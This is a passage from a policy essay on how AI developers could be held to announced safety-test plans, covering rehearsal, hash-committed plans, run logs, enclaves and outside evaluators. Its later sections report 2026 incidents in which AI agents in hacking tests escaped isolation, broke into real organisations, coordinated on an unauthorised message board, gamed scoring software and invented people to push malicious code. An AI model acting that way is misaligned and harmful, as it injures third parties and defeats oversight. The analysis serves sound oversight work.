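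Kaur proposes four reforms: preregistering a test plan, publishing the uncertainty in each result, having independent bodies hold secret test sets, and using independent evaluators. The plan would list the types of harm, the lowest rate of harm that the test could detect, how testers will choose prompts, and the decision rule. Kaur is right not to rely on preregistration alone, since a developer can preregister a bad test.

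### What a dated plan would expose

How much a notice rule could limit selective reporting depends on what the notice contains. If the notice gives only a subject and a date, it exposes selective reporting only when a developer announces a test and never publishes the results.

A full plan that also identified the saved version of the model would reveal much more. The table compares the two, assuming someone checks the plan against the results.

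| What the developer does | Notice of subject and date | Full dated plan |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't publish a test it announced | Exposed | Exposed |
| Changes the measure or pass mark after seeing the results | Not exposed | Exposed |
| Drops tasks that the model solved | Not exposed | Exposed |
| Reports a different version of the model | Not exposed | Exposed |
| Announces one run, makes ten and reports the lowest | Not exposed | A breach of the plan, but exposed only if someone can see the extra runs |
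| Uses weak elicitation or a generous pass mark | Not exposed | Open to criticism, but allowed |
| Rehearses in private before filing | Not exposed | Not exposed |
| Runs a test it never announces and hides the result | Not exposed | Not exposed |

The plan deals well with choices a developer makes when writing up results after the test. Registration addresses the same choices in medicine, where Goldacre's team could spot them by comparing two documents. The plan deals poorly with anything that happens on the developer's computers before filing or outside the plan, because an outsider has no second document to compare.

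Notice would help only partly with weak elicitation. An expert who reads "no tools, one attempt, ten minutes" in a plan can object that the test is too weak. The objection is most useful before the test, so someone qualified has to read the plan in time, and even then it might not persuade the developer. An expert also can't tell from a plan whether the engineers really tried, because "standard prompting" may describe either a careless prompt or a careful one.

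## What happens to notice when tests are cheap and endlessly repeatable?

Private rehearsal would be a small problem if developers ran only a few tests a year, but they run far more. In July 2026, Anthropic checked its hacking tests for models that had reached the internet by mistake. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs, counting only those in which Claude could have got online. Six of these runs had led to break-ins at three organisations.

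Anthropic seems to count each attempt at a challenge as a run. Its first hacking test, in February 2025, had 40 challenges. If that were typical, its 141,006 attempts would be equivalent to giving a whole hacking test about 3,500 times.

### What a run costs

Test costs vary widely, but most are trivial for a large developer. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median cost of $163 for one run of SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of fixing bugs in real software. A full run of *CFAgentBench* (2026), which tests construction finance tasks, would cost about $57 at Anthropic's list prices for Claude Opus 4.8. *EarthVerse* (2026), which tests scientific work on natural hazards, cost $3,271.57 to run with Claude Fable 5 and $44.19 with DeepSeek V4 Flash. These figures use customer prices, and a developer presumably pays less to run its own model.

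*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) reports 21,730 attempts at tasks by nine models on nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000, or less than $2 an attempt. Spreading the work over hundreds of virtual machines cut the time from weeks to hours.

Outsiders find the same tests expensive. *EarlyEval* (2026) points out that a development cycle can involve dozens of runs, which makes frequent testing too expensive for many practitioners. *The Price of Progress* (2025) warns that rising costs are shutting out independent and academic testers. But Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) notes that the cost of evaluation still looks negligible next to the $50 million to $100 million it can cost to train a leading model. So a university that receives the notice may struggle to pay for even one repeat of a test that a developer can easily afford to rehearse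 ten times.

Developers also test many versions of the same model. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says it generally evaluates multiple checkpoints throughout training. In an early version of its safety framework, OpenAI promised to run tests at least every time the effective computing used in training doubled. That schedule is sparse, since the second half of a training run, measured in computing, contains only one doubling. The research group EleutherAI released 2,464 checkpoints of its small Pythia models, and Hugging Face cites a warning that testing them all could cost more than the original training.

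Some tests are still slow and expensive. In PaperBench, a model has to reproduce 20 research papers from scratch, and Hugging Face puts the cost at about $9,500 a run. MLE-Bench gives a model 24 hours on each of 75 machine-learning competitions, which takes 1,800 hours of processor time. Human uplift trials compare people working with and without a model's help. The Frontier Model Forum calls them "extremely resource intensive" and suggests running them periodically instead of for every model. Anthropic skipped these trials for Opus 5's biology assessment because it didn't consider the model more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

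Advance notice would suit a human trial well. The developer has to recruit participants and book their time, so it knows the date weeks ahead and can't quietly repeat the trial overnight. A long agent task is easier to repeat. Its $75,000 cost is a lot for a university, but a company that spends a thousand times as much on training can afford it.

### Ten thousand runs in a quarter

Suppose a developer saves 40 checkpoints in three months. It runs 25 tests on each checkpoint, ten times each to average out random variation. That makes 10,000 runs, or about 110 a day. At $163 each, they would cost $1.63 million, or 1.6% to 3.3% of the training cost that Hugging Face describes.

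| Unit of notice | Notices per quarter | What the recipient learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each run | 10,000 | The checkpoint, test and time of every run | Far too many for anyone to read |
| Each test | 25 | The method and pass mark of each test | The recipient doesn't know how often the developer will run it |
| Quarterly programme | 1 | All the tests, the testing schedule and the number of repeats | Plans can change a lot in three months |

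Reading the 10,000 notices at 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours, so the regulator would need about five full-time staff to read one company's filings. Software could file the notices and other software could count them. That might be worth doing, but the result would be a log of tests, and no one would act on it as a warning.

An expert could spend a day on each of the 25 notices and still have time in the quarter to argue with the developer about a weak method. But if each notice covers the test on all 40 checkpoints, it represents 400 runs. Unless the developer had also committed to a number of runs and a way of combining the scores, it could publish the most convenient run.

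The quarterly programme can include those commitments. It also lets an expert see the tests together and notice, for example, that none of the 25 gives the model internet search. But the developer has to plan three months ahead, and testing can move much faster than that. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes tests from "the past few days" and a conclusion reached "last night".

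### How rehearsal defeats an honest notice

Suppose the developer wants to show that its latest checkpoint can't give much help with biological weapons. It could go about it like this:

1. It runs the biology test in private with four set-ups, which differ in their prompts and tools.
2. It finds that the model looks safe 20% of the time with the first set-up, 30% with the second, 50% with the third and 90% with the fourth, which has no tools.
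3. It files a notice that names the checkpoint, the pass mark and the fourth set-up.
4. It waits as long as the rule requires, runs the test once and publishes the result.

If the developer had picked a set-up at random, it would have had a 48% chance of a reassuring result. Rehearsal raises that chance to 90% without any false statement in the notice. Ten private runs of each set-up would cost $6,520 at $163 a run. The developer could use the same method to choose a flattering checkpoint or set of questions.

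Rehearsal doesn't help a developer exploit luck, however. If all four set-ups had the same 20% chance of making the model look safe, the developer could get a low score in private by trying repeatedly, but the announced run would be a fresh attempt with a 20% chance. Requiring notice followed by one honest run therefore stops developers from picking a lucky result to publish. They can still get a low score through weak elicitation, such as leaving out tools or writing a lazy prompt.

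Banning rehearsal would be a mistake, because engineers need trial runs to find broken tasks and crashing software. Trial runs also help them learn which measures are informative. In an RNA design test for Opus 5, Anthropic added two measures because it had found they better separated its most recent models. Anthropic explained this reason, and it is a good one, but nobody could have known it without looking at earlier results.

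### When does a test begin?

Much of the testing inside an AI company has no clear start, unlike a human trial, which starts on the day the first participant begins.

Training can also measure a model's capabilities. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's attempts at tasks and adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. If the tasks are hacking exercises, the scores also measure hacking ability. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers can monitor training with the same types of evaluation they use to compare finished models. A biology benchmark might run automatically every night as a training metric, and an engineer might later paste one of the scores into a safety report. That score would become evidence only after the test had run, too late for the developer to give advance notice.

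Ordinary work can also turn into a test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes letting some staff use a model the company had trained for long tasks. They saw failures that its pre-release evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to build new evaluations. No one could have given advance notice of these discoveries because they were unplanned.

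An engineer might ask a new model to tidy up some code and see it find a serious security hole. She then gives it three more programs, and it finds holes in two of them. By the fourth program she is clearly testing the model, though she was just doing her job when she started. If the notice rule covers her from the start, every conversation with the model needs a notice. If it covers only planned tests, a developer can avoid it by encouraging its engineers to experiment without a plan.

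### A notice about last month's model

In the example, the developer saves a new checkpoint about every two days. If it had to give two weeks' notice before testing a named checkpoint, it would have saved six newer ones by the time the test began. It could still test the old checkpoint, but the result would describe a model its engineers were no longer working on. If the developer instead gave notice for "the latest checkpoint", the recipient wouldn't know which model would be tested.

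Results go out of date in the same way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking, the first of its models to do so. Four days earlier, OpenAI had restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. The assessment was still useful, because a later version will probably be at least as good at hacking. A reassuring result would have been much less useful, because further training could easily have made it obsolete. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it is also hard to predict a finished model's abilities from its early checkpoints.

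The tests themselves can also change. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, meaning that the test material might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. If OpenAI had set its test programme in the spring, it couldn't have included those flaws, and a rule holding it to that programme would have left it with the less trustworthy score.

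### What would repair the rule?

Requiring **notice only of tests for credit** might mean 25 notices for the checkpoint the developer plans to release and none for the other 39. It would also settle most of the boundary cases, because the curious engineer would have to give notice only if the company wanted to cite her work as evidence of safety. But the developer could still rehearse in exploratory tests without giving notice.

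Such a rule should stop developers from using unannounced results as reassurance but still require them to take those results seriously as warnings. If an unannounced run shows that a model can break into a bank, the developer shouldn't be able to disregard the result because it never filed a notice. With OpenAI's long-running model, for example, some of the most important evidence came from outside the company's formal tests.

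**A fixed model version** addresses the problem of models changing after they are tested. The developer files a checksum of the tested checkpoint, so an inspector can later check whether the released model is the same. If it differs, the developer has to explain the change or test again. Testing the final version is affordable, since running all 25 tests ten times takes 250 runs, or about $41,000 at $163 each. A developer that can afford hundreds of exploratory runs has little excuse for releasing a version it didn't test, unless the test needs human volunteers or takes several weeks.

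Freezing one version doesn't tell anyone why the developer chose it. For its automated biology tests of Opus 5, Anthropic's rule was to report the highest score from any checkpoint. On one virology task, that score was 0.802, just above Anthropic's mark of 0.80, so a developer free to choose the checkpoint could quite possibly have published a score below the mark. Taking the highest of many scores slightly overstates a model's ability, through luck, but that is the safer error in a test for danger.

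Disclosing the number of runs lets readers judge how much choice the developer had over which results to report. Anthropic, for example, reported that it sampled eight attempts from each model on the RNA task. But the count will expose rehearsal only if it includes runs on earlier checkpoints, discarded set-ups and near-copies of the test. Otherwise, the developer can change one question and restart the count.

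Such counting is possible. Anthropic says it generally stores records of its benchmark evaluations, and it published its figure of 141,006 a week after starting its review. But readers have to trust the count unless outsiders can detect runs that the developer leaves out.

Rehearsing for a test is harder when the developer hasn't seen the questions, because it can't choose tasks its model does badly on or train the model to fail them. Many existing tests lack this protection. Hugging Face cites a review of 17 agent benchmarks in which seven held back no questions and another five held back the wrong kind.

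Unpublished test questions can still be familiar to the developer. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied the RNA task and graded the models' answers, and Anthropic has good reason to think that the unpublished sequences weren't in its training data. But Anthropic had already used the task on earlier models, and a developer that has done this can learn which set-ups do well on it, even if the model has never seen the answers. For the questions to be new to the developer as well, an outside body would have to write new ones and supply them only when the announced test begins. This is expensive, and the developer could still rehearse on similar questions or use a poor set-up on the day.

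**A standing programme** replaces single notices with rules the developer follows all quarter. For example, the developer could promise to give all 25 tests to every fourth checkpoint, repeat each test ten times and report the highest average. With ten checkpoints tested, that would be 2,500 runs under one notice. The notice stays current as training continues, because its rule for choosing checkpoints also covers later ones. Rehearsal also becomes less useful, since the developer can't wait for a checkpoint with favourable results before deciding to test.

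The developer could still rehearse the tests before it writes the programme. It would also need to be free to add tests, because engineers who get a surprising result should be able to run a follow-up that night and record it later. A developer might abuse this freedom, but it would have to list each addition, and an official could ask for an explanation if half the tests in a quarter were added this way.

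OpenAI has used a standing rule of this kind for monitoring. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company now monitors all reinforcement learning and all evaluations involving tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company later extended the rule to all use of Astra with tools. The monitoring applies without anyone first having to decide whether a session is training, testing or ordinary work. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A notice programme could use the same trigger with much less computing, because it would only have to record the activity.

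### Fixed dates or release dates?

Most AI duties now in force depend on a model's release, and a notice rule could too, by requiring the developer to announce its final round of tests before launch. That would be convenient because developers already prepare a system card then. But METR argues that testing before release does little about several dangers that start earlier. During development, a thief could steal the model, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals its developer did not intend.

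In one of Anthropic's accidents, an internal research model couldn't reach its simulated target, so it scanned roughly 9,000 real ones and broke into a company's application. It stopped when it identified the target as real. Anthropic says it routinely tests such prototypes and doesn't plan to release this one generally, so a notice duty tied to release would never have applied to it.

Release is also a bad time to ask for careful work. The company wants to launch, and its safety staff are busy, so they will complete any new form quickly and perhaps badly. If all the paperwork is due at release, a company can also delay the paperwork by keeping its best model in-house.

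With fixed dates, the developer would file on, say, the first day of each quarter, whether or not it had anything to launch. It would report the tests it ran last quarter and those it planned for the next. A regulator would know on 2 April that a report due on 1 April was late. Under a release-based duty, a regulator that received no report couldn't tell whether the developer had no new model or was using one in-house.

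Anthropic already works to both schedules, publishing a system card with each release and, separately, a Risk Report covering all its models at the time. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi gives the interval between Risk Reports as three to six months. The person who led the new policy's development wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the requirements the policy replaced had been distorting the company's safety efforts. This supports the case for assessing models outside the rush before a launch, although the writer was defending their own design.

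The most serious objection to fixed reporting dates is that they can be too slow. OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it couldn't rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, and it told the public the next day. If it had waited for a report at the end of September, the news would have come almost eight weeks later. Staff couldn't cope with reports frequent enough to disclose a discovery like this in time, so a rule with fixed dates would need a separate duty to report alarming results at once.

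The right interval may also be shrinking. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025. If a three-month interval was reasonable then, the equivalent now is about six weeks. Between reports, everyone relies on tests of older models to judge newer ones, which works only if the older results left a comfortable margin and progress has been fairly steady.

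A developer could also time its tests around the reporting dates, for example by waiting until the day after it files to run a test it would rather not disclose. If each report had to cover every test since the last one, this would delay disclosure by at most a quarter. The tactic works better when reports are tied to release dates, because the developer can move those.

Reporting on a fixed schedule doesn't prevent vague or incomplete reports, either. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the Risk Reports but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of these reports. A reviewer can question what is in a report, but would need access to the company's records to find any test runs the report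 left out.

Even with fixed dates, the developer should still publish a system card at launch. A customer who gets a new model two weeks into the quarter shouldn't have to wait another ten to learn how it did in its safety tests. The card could cite the programme the developer had already filed, so that readers could see which of the planned tests had been run on the released version.

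## How could outsiders know about tests run in-house?

Outsiders can't observe an in-house AI test the way they can observe a test flight. If a quarterly report contains no biology result, the developer may have skipped the test, or it may have run the test and withheld a score it disliked. A notice rule is hard to enforce unless someone can tell these two cases apart.

Outsiders usually can't check a developer's tests by rerunning them, because developers typically publish scores and summaries without enough detail. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, cite an index that gave AI developers an average of 40 out of 100 for transparency in 2025. Their example of the problem is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026 with a technical report and a risk assessment. Two British institutes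 also published their own evaluations. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider this the most cooperative disclosure currently available, but Anthropic had redacted key parts of the risk assessment, and outsiders still couldn't reproduce its safety claims.

### Sealing a plan in advance

A developer can use a hash commitment to prove that it wrote a test plan by a certain date, without letting anyone read the plan until later. The commitment uses a hash function, a type of checksum for which nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code.

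Suppose the plan reads: "Checkpoint 31, twelve hacking challenges, ten attempts at each, alarm if it solves six."

1. The developer picks a long random number, r, and computes c = H(plan, r).
2. It publishes c on 1 March. The code tells readers nothing about the plan.
3. It runs the test on 8 March.
4. It publishes the plan and r along with the results. Anyone can now compute H(plan, r) and check that the answer is c.

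The random number prevents a rival from hashing a few thousand likely plans to see which one matches c. If the model solves seven challenges, the developer can't later claim that it had set the alarm threshold at eight, because the edited plan won't produce c.

The match proves that the plan existed when the developer published c and hasn't changed since. The date has to come from an outside source, such as a public register, because a developer can set its own clock to any date. Even with a match, the developer could still have rehearsed the test in February.

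A sealed plan also doesn't show that the developer sealed no others. The developer could seal twelve plans, each with a different alarm threshold from one to twelve, and open whichever one suits the result. A register can prevent this if it shows how many plans each developer has sealed and sets a deadline for opening them all, because the eleven unopened plans would then look suspicious.

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) locked an AI evaluation in a similar way, though publicly. The study tested whether three leading models could work out the laws of imaginary worlds, such as one where force is proportional to speed. For each world, Zhang put the predictions, prompts, pass criteria and scoring scripts in a single file before collecting any official data. He wrote the file's hash in its header and tagged that version in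 the project's history. Software recomputed the hash at every later change and rejected the change if the result didn't match the recorded hash. To fix a real flaw, Zhang had to create a new version and flag the difference in the results.

One researcher can do this, so a large developer could easily copy it. Zhang says that tampering would be visible in the project's history, but the project's owner can rewrite that history, so this is true only if somebody else keeps a copy. The lock also covers only what happened after it, and Zhang could have made earlier practice runs that left no sign in the file.

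### A record of every run

The obvious remedy for hidden runs is a log that nobody can edit without detection. Each entry gets a hash, a short code computed from the entry and the previous hash, hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁). If the developer sends the latest hash to a regulator every evening, it can't later delete an alarming run from Tuesday without changing every hash since then, including those the regulator already holds. Web browsers already rely on similar public logs to catch forged website certificates, so the technology is mature.

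This type of log reveals deleted or edited entries, but not runs that were never logged. The developer's testing software should therefore write an entry automatically when a run starts, before anyone knows the score, so that an abandoned run leaves an entry with no result. An engineer could still hide a test by running it with different software.

Inspectors might find some of those runs through records of computing use. They would add up the work the company's chips did in a month, subtract the training, customer use and logged tests that the company had declared, and ask about the rest. This should work for an undeclared training run, which uses an enormous amount of computing, but it has almost no chance of revealing a single test. A $163 run of a coding test is about 0.0003 per cent of a $50 million training budget, and no company's accounts are that exact. Even the 10,000 runs in the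 earlier example came to only a few per cent.

### Proving that a model got a score

A log entry can still be false. The developer might record a score of 12% for a model that got 60%, or test a weaker model and give it the wrong name. Secure hardware can rule this out.

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip computes a hash of the program and puts it in a report, which it signs with a key that the owner can't extract. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a further step that prevents the owner from passing off an old report as new. The person checking sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, and the chip includes it in the signed report.

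*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used enclaves to test AI models. The developer loads its encrypted model and the auditor loads encrypted questions, and neither can see what the other supplied. The enclave runs the test, then signs a statement that links the hashes of the model and the test to the score. The statement goes into a public log. Later, a customer can check that the model answering her questions is the one that was tested.

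The prototype was slow. It ran a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on ordinary processors because its enclaves didn't work with the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run AI.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, in an enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processor, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

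Schnabl and colleagues put the extra cost over a GPU at 21.7 times, but that figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave multiplied the cost by a further 2.2, so by their own prices the full system cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. They also had to compress the model to make it fit, and it scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on the GPU.

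Schnabl and colleagues (2025) expect that GPUs with built-in enclaves could cut the overhead to about five times. At that rate, the 250 runs on a final model in the earlier example would cost about $200,000 instead of $41,000, which a leading developer could afford. The estimate is untested for the largest models, which need many GPUs at once, and the same paper noted that the technology didn't support this. The hardware is improving, though, and *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a system that attests an Intel processor and an Nvidia H200 GPU together.

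An enclave would expose a swapped model, an altered question or an invented score, if the chip's maker is honest and nobody has broken the chip's security. It wouldn't expose rehearsal outside the enclave. A developer might also cut the enclave's connection if it expected a bad score, and Schnabl and colleagues leave that type of attack out of their analysis. Logging the start of each run would help here too.

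A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the model or needing the special chip. Schnabl and colleagues describe existing methods as "orders of magnitude slower", so for now these proofs are of little use for a long test on a large model.

### Letting outsiders run the test

If an outside body writes the questions, runs the test and keeps the scores, the developer can't hide the results from it. The outside body also knows how many times the test was run and can compare its score with the developer's. A much higher outside score would suggest that the developer had tested weakly or reported selectively, though it wouldn't show which.

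What outsiders can know about in-house tests depends on the access they get. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, reviewed public evaluation reports and found that evaluators can often do little more than send prompts and read answers. They get limited information about the model, can't verify much of it, and usually have only days to work. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

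Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Some internal data, such as the probability of each word | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | Everything, including the means to train the model further | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the results |

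Charnock and colleagues match these levels of access to three standards in the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Deeper access lets evaluators draw out abilities that prompting alone would miss. It also carries risks for the developer, since an evaluator who can see the model's word probabilities can work out details of its design. They think secure interfaces and confidentiality agreements can manage most of these risks, and point to other industries that admit auditors to sensitive sites.

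Access to a developer's information helps outsiders detect unannounced tests more than access to its model does. An evaluator can probe a model for a month without learning that the developer ran the same biology test in March. Evaluators have often had to ask the developer about such tests. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence that the results weren't misleading. Such answers are useful because a company takes a risk by lying in writing, but outsiders still have to trust that they are true.

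Access has since widened. In the first half of 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them, according to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026).

### Evaluators inside the company

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held around fifteen interviews. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the team saw data on training, computing use and the scores of unreleased models.

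In the system card for Haiku 5.5, a released model, Anthropic said its progress was 1.7 times as fast as before. METR estimated 1.9 times, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, from benchmark scores that included unreleased ones. METR said its figure was higher because it included newer models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, there were three recent ones, which finished training between July and October. The gap between the two figures is well within the margin of error, but a reader with only the published scores couldn't have known that the newer models existed.

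METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration of AI development, which no one could have learned from the public report alone.

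The public has to take much of it on trust, however. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, with a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

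Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that what drives the speed-up is commercially sensitive and that revealing it would help others go faster. This is a fair reason to hide training methods but a poor one to hide a count of test runs, which would hardly help a rival build a better model.

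In October, Anthropic began a separate and more permanent arrangement. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. None of the three exclusions seems to cover test records, so METR could presumably look up how many times Anthropic ran a test before reporting a result.

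No other evaluator has this much freedom yet. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess, but Anthropic still chooses them. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing examiners in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison is generous, since banks can't choose or dismiss their examiners.

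Six people also can't read everything, since Anthropic's review of its hacking tests alone covered 141,006 runs. Embedded evaluators could take a random sample of runs and trace each one to a notice or a report, which would probably catch routine omissions. A test that someone had deliberately kept out of the usual systems would be much harder to find, and the evaluators would then depend on staff to mention it.

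### Audits and whistleblowers

An auditor who visits once or twice a year can do a similar check with less access, by comparing the register of plans, the run log and the published results. However, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" has got ahead of the science, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. She is mainly concerned with whether humans could lose control of AI, for which no settled measurements exist. A filed test plan is easier to audit, because an auditor can establish whether a company ran 25 named tests ten times each on a named checkpoint even if experts disagree about what the scores mean.

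Outsiders may learn of deliberate concealment only if an employee reports it. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report a breach of that law or a serious danger from catastrophic risk. But an engineer who knows that her company ran a biology test five times and published one result may currently have no breach to report. She would have one if a rule required the company to disclose all five runs.

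An employee who knows about a hidden test would also need to be willing to speak. Several Boeing employees knew about the slow simulator result and didn't report it. CNA reports that METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which might suit someone who would never approach a regulator or a journalist. An evaluator who privately asks fifteen people whether the company ran any tests it didn't record has a reasonable chance that one will answer honestly, especially if hiding a run requires several engineers to cooperate.

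## Can a test endanger outsiders, and who should be told?

A developer that hides a bad test result misleads people about its model. A hacking test can do more direct harm if the model attacks a real company's computers instead of the simulated ones. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google did this. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was one of the testers.

### Nine days at Hugging Face

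Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a highly capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards its customers get, and it thought it had cut the test off from the internet.

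In its technical report, OpenAI says its agents (models working on their own with tools) reached the internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. They obtained some internal data and four private code repositories. They also misused accounts or systems belonging to customers of two other services.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents using an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. About 1,200 agents used the board over the week. To get a good score, the agents spent days looking for ways to make the scoring software accept cheating.

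Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It reported the attack to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its research systems on 19 July and linked it to the breach on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. By the time Hugging Face learned who had attacked it, nine days had passed since the break-in began.

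### One testing firm, four developers

Irregular, a security firm, runs hacking tests for AI developers. In one test, the model helps a malicious employee steal data from an invented company. The engineers checked whether the company's name was already in use, but missed a little-known real website with the same name. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the test machines had internet access by mistake, and that different models attacked the real site, which they took to be part of the exercise.

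Anthropic found its three incidents on 24 July, began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July and disclosed the incidents on 30 July. The earliest dated from April, so the first organisation affected may have waited about three months to be told. In the most serious incident, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour.

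Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that one of OpenAI's models had also broken into a real website. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 4 August, separately from the Hugging Face case. That week, Meta confirmed a similar incident in which its model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into the systems of an organisation that Meta did not name. SiliconANGLE reported in mid-August that Meta was still investigating.

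Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May, but Google confirmed this only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported it. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said it had no need to announce the intrusions because Gemini had stopped before doing further damage, so its safety checks had worked. This is a reasonable defence of the model, but it is a weak reason for not disclosing the intrusions, because other developers were using the same testing firm and companies hit by unexplained intrusions that spring would have wanted to know about the tests.

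### A test with the internet switched on

AISI gave its agents internet access because real attackers have it. From 25 July, it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took action against real people and organisations in ten of those runs. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm.

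The table sets out who was affected and when they heard.

| Test | When models reached real systems | Who was affected | When they were told |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, in-house | Hugging Face broken into 11–13 July | Hugging Face and customers of two other services | Hugging Face on 20 July |
| Anthropic, with Irregular | From April | Three organisations | From 27 July |
| OpenAI, with Irregular | No date given | Owner of one website | Irregular gives no date |
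| Meta, with Irregular | Still under investigation in mid-August | One organisation | Irregular gives no date |
| Google, with Irregular | May | Three companies | Irregular gives no date |
| AISI | 25–28 July | GitHub (a site for sharing code), some of its users and others | GitHub before AISI published its account |

The victims in the four Irregular rows may overlap, since several developers' models attacked the same website.

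### Would a warning have helped?

A rule requiring aviation-style hazard notices would not have helped the victims of Anthropic's tests, because Anthropic and Irregular thought the tests were isolated from the internet. Even if they had known about the connection, they could not have said whom to warn. One victim was a security company whose scanner happened to install the malicious package, and the model had no information about that company.

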